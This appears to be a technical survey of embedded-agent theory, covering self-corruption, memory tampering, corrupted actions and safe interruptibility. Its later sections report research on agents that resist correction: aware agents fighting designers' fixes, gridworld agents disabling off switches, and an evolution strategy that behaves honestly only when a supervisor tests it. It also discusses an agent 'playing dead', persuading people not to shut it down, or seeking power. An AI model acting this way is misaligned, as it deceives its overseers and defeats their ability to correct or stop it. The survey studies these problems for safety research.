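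Suppose the robot's present life is worth 0.7, and the gambit is worth 1 if the offer is genuine and 0 if it isn't. The robot should accept if it thinks the offer is more than 70% likely to be genuine. It can therefore be rational for the robot to give up its ability to choose, even though it can't correct a mistake afterwards.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011), the environment can also write to the code. At each step the agent sends out an action and a proposed next version of its code. The environment returns an observation o and the code c that will actually run next. A device outside the world runs the code instantly, however much computation it needs. The agent chooses the action a with the highest value of

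v(h, a) = sum over o and c of ρ(o, c | h, a) × [w × u(h′) + v(h′, c(h′))]

Here h is the history so far, h′ is the history after the new step, and ρ gives the agent's probabilities for what the environment will return. The utility u(h′) is the latest reward if the agent is a reinforcement learner, and w is the weight the agent gives to that step. In the last term, c(h′) is the action that the returned code would choose. AIXI's formula has a maximum there, whereas this agent plans only one step and predicts its later actions from its later code.

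That change is enough to make the robot careful about its processor. Suppose it has ten jobs left, each worth 0.7 if done outside the hot room. One job in the hot room would be worth 1, but before the robot can clean, radiation there has a 0.4 chance of replacing its code with a program that never earns anything. Staying out is worth 10 × 0.7 = 7. Going in for one job and then doing the other nine outside is worth 0.6 × (1 + 9 × 0.7) = 4.38. The robot should go in only if the chance of a rewrite is below about 4%, whereas the limit was 30% when the radiation affected a single action.

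The returned code is part of the percept, so the agent can learn about rewriting like anything else. The agent can use what it learns only if the environment later restores its original code, or if it learns by watching other machines. The formula also handles the sink-or-swim case, at least when the agent's life has a fixed last step. A robot that expects its code to come back unchanged can work out that this code would make it swim, so it jumps. But the agent gets the advantages of both kinds of planning only because a perfect outside machine runs its code and nothing can alter its history.

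Ring and Orseau present most of their results as "statements" backed by "arguments", not as theorems. One statement concerns a survival agent, whose utility is 1 whenever its code is the original and 0 otherwise. If an environment deletes the code for one step each time the agent takes a certain action, the agent eventually stops taking that action, so it would never discover if the action later became harmless.

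They also give the agent a "delusion box", a device that lets it replace its observations, including its rewards, with anything it chooses. Suppose the agent's code can only be the original or a simpleton that sets every reward to 0. The original code would set the box to give a reward of 1 forever, so the agent gets 1 for exactly as long as that code survives. The best reinforcement learner then behaves just like the survival agent. It guards its processor carefully but cleans nothing, so an agent can protect its code without doing its job. Ring and Orseau favour an agent that seeks knowledge instead of reward, because it can't learn anything about the outside world from the box.

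### Memory that can change

In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), Orseau and Ring let the environment alter the agent's memory but not its code. At every step, the environment outputs the whole history that the agent will remember. They call a memory true if it has one entry for each step so far and the environment has never changed an earlier entry. Otherwise, they call it counterfeit.

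An agent can sometimes prove that its memory is false by recomputing its choices from the percepts it remembers, as hardened AIXI does, and finding a remembered action it would not have taken. This proof assumes that nothing interferes with the agent's actions. In the hot room, something may have switched the agent's action to "break" and the memory may have recorded it accurately, so a mismatch shows only that something interfered with either the action or the memory.

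A memory can also pass this test and still be wrong. Orseau and Ring describe an environment that lets the memory grow by N entries, deletes half of them, changes the last observation that remains, and then repeats the process. The agent would have chosen every action in the shortened record, so the test detects no tampering. If N is 10, after 1,000 steps the agent remembers only about 500, and the environment has tampered with its memory about 100 times.

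A reliable clock would reveal the missing entries, but Orseau and Ring argue that this would not always be enough. Agents that seek reward or accurate predictions often settle into predictable behaviour. Once an environment can predict what the agent would do after a long run of 0s and after a long run of 1s, it can switch the memory back and forth between the two without creating a mismatch. They think a knowledge-seeking agent with a clock could be fooled only a limited number of times, because its actions are harder to predict, but they don't prove this. Encrypting the memory would help only in environments that let the agent control what they store.

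Altered memory can provably make random choices necessary. Suppose there are two actions, and the environment gives the agent the same memory at the second and third steps. From the third step on, the agent gets a reward of 1 only if its action differs from its second one, and after every failure the environment gives it that same memory again. A deterministic agent repeats its action whenever it has the same memory, so it never earns a reward, while an agent that chooses by coin toss earns 0.5 on average.

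This is awkward for hardened AIXI, which must be deterministic. Orseau and Ring leave open how an agent that acts at random could check its memory, and how any agent could do so if its code might have changed too.

### How probable is a memory?

An agent that can't verify its memory can still weigh the possible explanations for it. Suppose the robot remembers three visits to a new room, each with a reward of 1. A visit gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 if the room is good and 0.3 if it is bad, and a reward of 0 otherwise. Before its visits, the robot thought the room was 25% likely to be good. The safe room is still worth 0.7.

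Now suppose that radiation has a 0.3 chance of flipping each stored reward. In the good room, the robot can remember a 1 because it received 1 and the memory survived, or because it received 0 and the memory flipped. The total probability is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. In the bad room it is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42.

| | Chance of remembering 1, 1, 1 if the room is good | The same if it is bad | Probability that the room is good | Value of the room |
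|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory certainly intact | 0.729 | 0.027 | 90% | 0.84 |
| Each entry flips with probability 0.3 | 0.287 | 0.074 | 56% | 0.64 |

A robot that trusts its memory goes into the new room, while one that allows for the radiation takes the safe room. The memory's contents are also some evidence that it is accurate. Before reading the three entries, the robot would put the chance that all of them survived at 0.7³, or 34%. After reading 1, 1, 1, it would put the chance at about 55%, because three real successes in a good room are a fairly likely explanation.

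This robot knows how many visits it made and how often its memory fails. Orseau and Ring's agent knows neither. It has only its present memory m, and the environment may have produced m at any step. There is also a regress: to judge what it did earlier, the agent has to know what it remembered at the time, and to plan ahead it has to predict what it will do when it no longer remembers the present. Orseau and Ring avoid this by treating all past action sequences of the same length as equally likely. The probability of m is then the sum, over every environment q, step t and sequence of t actions that would lead to m, of

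w_q × (γₜ / Γ) × 1/|A|ᵗ

where w_q is the starting weight of the environment and |A| is the number of actions. The factor γₜ/Γ is the share of the total weight Γ that the agent gives to step t. Later steps have to count for less, because equal weights over infinitely many steps would not have a finite sum.

The formula can give a surprisingly high probability that the robot's memory is false. Suppose there are two actions, and the memory is a random-looking string of ten bits. In a "copycat" environment, which takes 5 bits to describe, the memory is a list of the robot's past actions. In a "static" environment, the robot has this same memory at every step, whatever it does. This environment takes 15 bits to describe because the description must include the memory. The copycat produces this memory only at step ten, and only after one of 2¹⁰ possible sequences of actions. If the discount factor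 is 0.9, step ten has 3.9% of the total weight, so the copycat contributes 2⁻⁵ × 2⁻¹⁰ × 0.039. The static environment contributes 2⁻¹⁵, so the memory is about 26 times as likely to be false as accurate.

If the agent counted only the first appearance of each memory and dropped the discount, the two would be equally probable. Orseau and Ring mention this option but aren't sure it gives the right probability in general, and they suggest there may be no perfect way to assign one.

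The hypothesis that the environment is static does little harm to the robot's decisions. If it were true, none of the robot's actions would make any difference, so the robot's choice depends on the other hypotheses. Someone who plants a false memory to make the robot do something is a more serious threat, and the formula offers no special protection against that.

### Agents that their environment computes

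*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) puts the whole agent into the environment in two steps. In the first, which Orseau and Ring call space embedding, the agent's code and memory are in the environment. The agent proposes its next state and the environment determines what that state will be, but a device outside the environment still does the agent's computing. Unlike AIXI, such an agent can in principle predict that people will upgrade its code.

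Space embedding also rules out some guarantees. For any agent, there is an environment that detects its code and always gives it a reward of 0, while giving every other agent a reward of 1. So no reinforcement learner can do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run, and any guarantee of robustness has to assume something about the environment.

Space-time embedding removes the outside device, so that the environment also runs the agent's program. Nothing then separates the agent from the rest of the world except its designers' decision to call a certain group of bits the agent. The best agent is

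π\* = the π₁ in Πˡ with the highest V(π₁)

where

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = sum over πₜ in Π of ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ × u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π₁ | The initial program, which the designers choose |
| l | The greatest length, in bits, that the designers allow for π₁ |
| Πˡ | All programs of at most l bits |
| πₜ | Whatever is in the agent's part of the world at step t |
| Π | Everything that could be there, of any length |
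| ρ | The designers' probabilities for what comes next, given what has been there so far |
| u | The utility, from 0 to 1, of what has been there so far |
| γₜ | The weight of step t, chosen so that the total over all steps is finite |
| V | The expected weighted utility from that point on |
| π\* | The best initial program |

The formula has no separate actions or percepts, and its only choice is the designers' choice of π₁. ρ covers everything that happens afterwards, including radiation, repairs and the program's own calculations. Suppose a fast program earns a utility of 1 per step but has a 10% chance of being wiped out after each step. A second program keeps checking itself for errors, which reduces its utility to 0.8 per step but lowers the chance of being wiped out to 1%. Over ten equally weighted steps, the fast program earns 6.5 on average and the self-checking one earns 7.6. Over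 three steps, the fast program does better, with an average of 2.7 against 2.4.

Neither program has to understand radiation to get its score. Orseau and Ring regard this as an advantage because they don't have to specify how an agent should reason about itself, since the best program will do so if such reasoning helps.

They also describe an agent in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Its utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern, its "heart", survives. Small moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart, so the best initial program is the one that keeps it intact for longest on average. The rest of the agent may change completely, or spread across the grid until its boundary can no longer be identified.

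Wyeth and Hutter accept that this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. The formula would rank the careful program above the fast one, but it doesn't help a designer find the careful program or the probabilities in ρ. Soares similarly objects that ρ already has to contain our beliefs about the world, so the formula does little to explain how an agent inside the world should form such beliefs. Orseau and Ring themselves write that we "greatly lack insight into ρ".

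The criticism is fair if one wants a design, but the formula is still a useful standard for judging designs. Hardened AIXI looks robust as long as only its actions can change, but under the space-time measure its score would also depend on what happens to its percept record and program.

Other papers also get more definite results by adding assumptions. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) defines an agent as an automaton simulated by its environment, and shows that the size of the automaton's internal state limits what it can do. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies an agent that treats its future versions as part of the environment and changes its code only if it can prove that the change is at least as good as a default action. The formula for the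 value of a change includes the probability that the boundary between agent and environment breaks down, multiplied by the expected utility if it does. This term can cover side-channel corruption, but the formula doesn't provide a way to calculate either number.

Fallenstein and Soares found that such an agent can trust its future versions too much. Suppose it wants someone or something to press a button at some point, and it can either press the button now or wait with its code unchanged. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have proved that the button will still get pressed later. Since the button gets pressed in both cases, it waits. Every later version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. An agent that uses a standard logical theory does press the button, because the Löbian obstacle keeps it from trusting its successor. But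 the same obstacle keeps it from justifying even obviously safe changes to its code.

### Self-corruption awareness

Everitt and Hutter provide a more practical way of describing whether an agent takes changes to itself into account. In their 2018 report, which they replaced a year later with one on reward tampering, they compare two ways of valuing a policy π at step t:

aware value = expected utility given do(πₜ = π)

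unaware value = expected utility given do(πₜ = πₜ₊₁ = πₜ₊₂ = … = π)

The word "do" means we set the policy ourselves instead of treating it as evidence. We compute the aware value by setting the policy once and letting the world change it afterwards. We compute the unaware value by assuming the agent will follow the same policy forever.

The robot with ten jobs left could do one job in the hot room and the other nine outside. The unaware value of this plan is 1 + 9 × 0.7 = 7.3, higher than the 7 it would get by staying out, so an unaware robot goes in. The aware value is 4.38, so an aware robot stays out.

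Everitt and Hutter conclude that an agent has a reason to avoid corruption if it is aware of it, but not otherwise. For proof they refer partly to *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt and colleagues, 2016). According to that paper, the possibility of self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of changing itself and judges the future by its current utility function. Of all these works, this paper comes closest to proving robustness. It shows that such an agent won't choose a change to itself that is bad by its present standards, but not how the agent learns which rooms will rewrite its code. Nor can an incentive stop a particle that the agent didn't expect.

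The condition on the current utility function matters because an aware agent protects only what its utility depends on. Suppose radiation could alter the robot's reward function so that it always returned 1. If the robot's utility is the sum of the rewards it receives, it will favour the change, but if it evaluates possible futures with its present reward function, it will predict that nothing gets cleaned and avoid the radiation. Everitt and Hutter consider a change of goals worse than most other accidents, because a robot with broken sensors usually does little, while a capable robot with the wrong goals may do a lot of damage.

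Awareness also makes an agent harder to correct. An aware agent will try to keep hackers away from its reward function, but it has the same reason to resist a designer who wants to fix an error in it. An unaware agent will not resist, though it also sees no benefit in upgrades to its own hardware or software. Correcting an unaware agent also won't correct any helper machines it has already built. Designers can make an unaware agent aware later without resistance, but an aware agent will resist being made unaware.

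Many practical learning algorithms are already either aware or unaware, though not by design. Everitt and Hutter note that algorithms that assume the best action at every later step, such as Q-learning, are usually unaware. Algorithms that learn the value of the policy they actually follow seem to be aware in at least some settings, including the grid with the bottle of whisky.

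## Corrupted actions in finite decision problems

Markov decision processes with finitely many states are the easiest setting in which to compare learners that allow for damage to themselves with learners that don't. In this setting, an algorithm can keep a separate value for every state and action, and researchers can prove what it converges to and check the result by running it.

### Whisky and gold

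The grid with the bottle of whisky comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small environments for testing whether agents behave safely. The agent moves towards a gold coin. It receives a reward of −1 for each step, 5 for drinking the whisky and 50 for reaching the coin, which ends the episode. Episodes last at most 100 steps. Drinking the whisky raises the agent's exploration rate, the fraction of its actions that it picks at random, to 0.9. The agent can see whether it has drunk the whisky.

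The whisky's reward offsets only five extra steps, and an agent that moves at random nine times out of ten usually wanders for much longer than that. The agent should therefore walk around the bottle.

Leike and colleagues tested two versions of Rainbow, a neural-network agent based on Q-learning. One kept the Q-learning update and the other used the update from Sarsa, another standard algorithm. They trained each version for a million steps with 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. The Q-learning version learned to drink the whisky, and the Sarsa version learned to avoid it. They didn't run A2C, the other agent in their study, on this grid because A2C has no exploration rate for the whisky to raise.

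Both updates move the estimated Q of the latest action towards a target:

Q-learning target = reward + γ × the highest Q among the next actions available

Sarsa target = reward + γ × the Q of the action actually taken next

In the radiation room example, "clean" has a Q-value of 1 inside the hot room and "break" has a Q-value of 0. If we ignore discounting, Q-learning's target for entering is 1 on every visit, whatever the robot does inside. Sarsa's target is 1 on six visits out of ten and 0 on the other four, so its estimate settles near 0.6 and the robot learns to choose the safe room. Q-learning makes the same assumption about later actions as AIXI's sequential planning, while Sarsa is closer to a one-step planner.

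A detail of the set-up supports this explanation. Rainbow normally adds up the rewards from several real steps, then adds an estimate of the rewards that follow. Leike and colleagues switched this off because, with three real steps, even the Q-learning version quickly learned to avoid the whisky. Those steps include some of the random actions the whisky causes, so the target reflects part of the damage.

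### Planning against an adversary

Sarsa has to suffer a fault before it can learn about it. A designer who expects faults can instead make them part of the problem. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, propose a criterion in which an adversary takes over with probability α at each step and does whatever is worst for the agent. The value of a policy π is then

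the minimum, over all adversary policies, of the expected discounted reward when each action comes from π with probability 1 − α and from the adversary with probability α

Suppose the adversary acts only inside the hot room. The robot selects "clean" and the adversary selects "break", so the room is worth (1 − α) × 1 + α × 0 = 1 − α. This equals the safe room's 0.7 when α is 0.3. The radiation corresponds to an α of 0.4, so the robot stays out.

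The result is different if α is the same everywhere and the adversary can also ruin the robot's work in the safe room. The safe room is then worth 0.7 × (1 − α), which is less than 1 − α for every α below 1, so the robot always enters the hot room. A single α can't represent radiation that affects only one room. Tessler and colleagues mention that α could depend on the state, but their experiments use one value throughout each task.

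They prove that with finitely many states there is always an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. It can be found by computing the agent's best policy against the current adversary, improving the adversary by one step, and repeating. Each round multiplies the largest error in the values by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9 the error falls by 90% within 22 rounds. This procedure requires a known environment. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) gives an algorithm that learns from experience instead, and proves that its total loss while learning grows about as slowly as any algorithm's can in the worst case.

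Planning for an adversary can make the robot too cautious about random faults. Suppose the hot room offers a third action, "wait", worth 0.6, and that a fault replaces "clean" with "wait" or "break" with probability 0.2 each. The room's expected value is 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.72, so the robot should enter. An adversary with an α of 0.4 would always choose "break", so the room's value under the criterion is 0.6 and the robot stays out.

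Tessler and colleagues also trained neural networks to control simulated robots, using an adversary with α = 0.1. Their convergence proof doesn't cover neural networks, but in most tasks the trained policies handled random actions and changes in the robot's mass better than ordinary policies did, and they often outperformed ordinary policies even without any disturbance. The method did worse than ordinary training at balancing a pole, possibly because the adversary was too strong for the agent to learn the task.

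In a second version of the criterion, the adversary blends its action with the agent's instead of replacing it. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025) study a similar disturbance, in which an adversary may shift each action by up to a fixed amount. Their algorithm assumes the worst shift at every later step, so it doesn't need to train a separate adversary. They prove that the exact version converges to the best policy. This model suits a motor that pushes slightly too hard, but not the radiation room, because "break" isn't a small change to "clean".

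### Which algorithms notice

Leike and colleagues explained the whisky result by a standard distinction between algorithms. An off-policy algorithm, such as Q-learning, can learn about one policy while following another. An on-policy algorithm, such as Sarsa, learns about the policy it follows. (Elsewhere in the theory of AIXI, the same words describe histories.)

Langlois and Everitt showed in 2021 that this explanation is incomplete. In their model, the modified-action decision process, the executed action may differ from the selected one, so there are two ways to run Sarsa. Empirical Sarsa uses the next executed action, while virtual Sarsa draws a fresh action from the agent's own policy. Both are on-policy, but in the hot room virtual Sarsa draws "clean" and gets a target of 1, as Q-learning does.

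Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the values that would be correct if no actions were modified. The proof requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, which the modification may prevent, for example if a supervisor always blocks one action.

Empirical Sarsa converges only if its equations have a solution, and they may not. In one counterexample, with γ = 0.9, action 1 is worth 2, action 2 is worth −2, and action 3 earns 1 and returns the agent to the start. If the agent's policy is to always choose action 3, it takes action 2 instead. An agent that plans to choose action 1 values action 3 at 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so it switches to action 3. The replacement then makes action 3 worth 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, so the agent switches back to action 1.

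Even where it converges, empirical Sarsa accounts for changes to its later actions but not to its present one. It therefore has the same weakness as self-reflective AIXI in a room that swaps actions. Langlois and Everitt tested this with three actions, worth 1, 0 and −1, and a rule that made an action less likely the more the policy favoured it. Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa always selected the action worth 1 and earned −0.46 on average. An evolution strategy, which tries out whole policies and keeps those with the highest total reward, mostly selected the action worth −1 and earned 0.55.

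The evolution strategy's advantage is less desirable when the modification comes from a supervisor. In the experiment where a supervisor tests a copy of the policy, the agent can do a task in simulation or in reality. Doing it honestly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either. If the copy exploits the flaw in simulation, the supervisor aborts the real task, which gives a reward of −3. 10% of the time, the agent ends up in the setting it didn't choose.

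| Algorithm | Setting it chooses | Behaviour in simulation | Behaviour it selects in reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Exploits | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Honest | Exploits | 2.7 |

Each algorithm ended with the policy shown in all 100 training runs. Q-learning ignores the supervisor and gets caught. Empirical Sarsa moves to the setting where nobody intervenes. The evolution strategy prevents the intervention by behaving well only when tested. An honest agent would have averaged 1.8. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably the most desirable of the four despite their low scores, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

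### When the designer changes the action

The main objection to making agents robust against changes to their actions is that an agent may learn to resist correction when it learns to guard its choices. A designer who interrupts a robot also changes its action, and the corruption function f represents that change in the same way as one caused by a stray particle.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives an example that is nearly the same as the radiation room but has the opposite verdict. A robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6, or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and brings it in, so it earns nothing.

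| Place | Value without changed actions | Value with them | Value of the alternative | What the designer wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot room, with radiation | 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | Stay out |
| Outside, with interruptions | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Go out |

The robot's designer wants it to keep fetching boxes and let the staff deal with the rain, but a robot that accounts for the interruptions stays inside.

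Suppose the person overrides the robot's action with "return", and the robot records "return". Hardened AIXI recomputes its choice, reads the event as "carry, 0", and learns that carrying fails half the time. Self-reflective AIXI learns to predict that it will execute "return" half the time. Both stay inside. Ordinary AIXI still believes that carrying always works, so it goes out, as the designer wants, for the same reason that it enters the hot room.

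An agent may go further and disable the means of interrupting it. Leike and colleagues also built a gridworld for this. The way to the goal passes through a cell where an interruption holds the agent until the episode ends, half the time. The agent can prevent this by taking a longer route over a button that disables the interruption. A2C learned to press the button, but the Q-learning version of Rainbow did not.

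Langlois and Everitt ran their four algorithms on versions of both grids:

| Algorithm | Drinks the whisky? | Disables the off switch? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Yes | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Evolution strategy | No | Yes |

None of the algorithms does what the designer wants in both cases, because each either accounts for changed actions or ignores them.

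Leike and colleagues suggest that robustness may need less research than badly specified goals. An agent usually gets more reward by becoming more robust, so it has an incentive to solve that problem itself, but it has no incentive to correct a faulty reward. Their own experiment shows a limit to this argument, because the Q-learning agent lost reward by drinking the whisky but its update rule gave it no incentive to stop. Where the argument holds, it strengthens the objection, since an agent that becomes more robust without help may also learn to avoid interruptions.

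### Safe interruptibility

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, treats the problem as one part of corrigibility, the aim of building an agent that lets its creators correct their mistakes. An interruption shouldn't teach the agent to avoid later ones. Orseau and Armstrong make this precise by describing interruptions as changes to the agent's policy. After history h, the probability of executing action a is

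θₜ × I(h) × π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θₜ × I(h)) × π(a | h)

Here π is the agent's own policy and π_INT is the policy the interruption imposes. I(h) is the probability that the situation calls for an interruption, and θₜ is the probability that the agent then obeys.

A policy is safely interruptible if, even while people continue to interrupt it, it eventually does as well as possible on the assumption that nobody will interrupt it again. For any I and π_INT, this must hold for some sequence θₜ that rises towards 1.

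Q-learning has this property. Its targets don't use the actions that interruptions impose, so it only needs to try every action often enough. Suppose that on its nth visit to a state the robot explores with probability 1/√n, and that θ is 1 − 1/√n. With m actions, the chance of trying any given one is at least 1/√n × 1/√n × 1/m = 1/(mn). The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the robot tries every action infinitely often. Its values therefore converge to those of an uninterrupted world, and in the warehouse it learns to go outside.

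Sarsa doesn't have the property because its targets include the imposed actions. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by drawing the next action from the agent's own policy instead, which is the idea behind virtual Sarsa.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" also gives a result for universal agents. It adapts an agent by Lattimore and Hutter rather than AIXI, because AIXI may never explore enough to learn the best policy. The agent finds the first environment on a list that fits its history and follows the best policy for that environment, with occasional bursts of random exploration. Despite interruptions, its average shortfall from optimal performance tends to zero in every deterministic computable environment, so even a very capable learner need not resist interruptions.

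The guarantee has a practical drawback, because θ stays below 1. For the universal agent, θ is 1 − 1/log(t + 1). With natural logarithms, that is about 0.93 after a million steps, so the agent could still ignore the button about one time in 14. With the rates above, Q-learning would have a 1 in 100 chance of ignoring it on its ten-thousandth visit to a state.

The result also depends on what the agent records. For Rainbow to ignore the off switch, Leike and colleagues had to change their program so that it learned from the imposed action rather than the one the agent had proposed. Safe interruptibility thus relies on leaving the proposed action out of the record, the same omission that keeps AIXI going back to the hot room.

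Langlois and Everitt point out that a designer can use this to get both behaviours from one algorithm. If a Q-learning robot records the selected action when radiation strikes and the imposed action when a person intervenes, it will stay out of the hot room and still go out in the rain. Someone must decide in advance which disturbances are hazards and which are corrections, and the hardware must be able to tell them apart. If an attacker imitated the designer's signal, the robot would treat the interference as a correction.

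### Work from 2025 and 2026

Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, extend the modified-action model to simulated drones that can't observe everything around them and so need a memory of recent traffic. While a pilot or a safety system is flying a drone, its network keeps updating that memory from manoeuvres it didn't choose, and the drones were more likely to crash after they regained control.

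Conrad and colleagues gave the network two extra inputs, the action it had last proposed and a flag showing whether something had replaced that action. The best of their three designs had 74% fewer collisions after interruptions than a standard network trained with the same kinds of interruption, and it flew no worse when there were no interruptions. The drone's inputs already reflected its executed actions, so the network now had information about both the proposed and the executed actions. The usual history doesn't provide both. The extra inputs helped the drone recover from an override, but the experiments didn't test whether it would try to avoid one.

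Other researchers have tried to build acceptance of correction into the agent's goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can do everything one would want of a corrigible agent across a broad class of finite problems. These problems include a shutdown action and an action that permanently replaces the rewards with a higher constant. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) shows how to convert any goal into one that accepts updates. The resulting agent meets four of the usual requirements: it shuts down when told to, doesn't prevent the command, doesn't provoke it, and otherwise pursues its goal. An extension covers the fifth, that any agents the agent creates should be corrigible too.

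*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that plans as if pressing its off button did nothing. This gives it no reason to guard the button. But if it learns that people will scrap a machine whose button seems broken, it may plan to "play dead" when they press it. Playing dead would reduce its reward, so it might try to persuade people not to press the button, or seek enough power to stop them.

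Ebtekar and Cohen propose a version of AIXI that decides when to hand over control. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's hypotheses include rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number. In an unfamiliar situation the agent can't rule out such a loss, and when its expected value falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor acts instead. They prove that if L is large enough, the agent's own planning never brings about a simple kind of event before a mentor has done so. If "the robot enters the hot room" is simple enough and the mentors always stay out, the robot stays out too, even though it knows nothing about radiation.

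This protection requires great caution. For an event that takes 20 bits to describe, L must be at least about a million times a constant. With L at a million, γ at 0.9 and a 20-bit environment, the proof gives an upper bound of about 140 million steps on which the agent must hand over for safety. The actual number may be lower, but Ebtekar and Cohen accept that nobody has yet tested the trade-off. They also warn that the agent might build a successor that lacks the same restraint and that a mentor might be unable to stop.

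*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises developers to put override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, where the agent can't tamper with them. This approach doesn't rely on the agent being indifferent to interruption. It would stop the gridworld agent from disabling its off switch, but the warehouse robot could still avoid interruptions by staying indoors.
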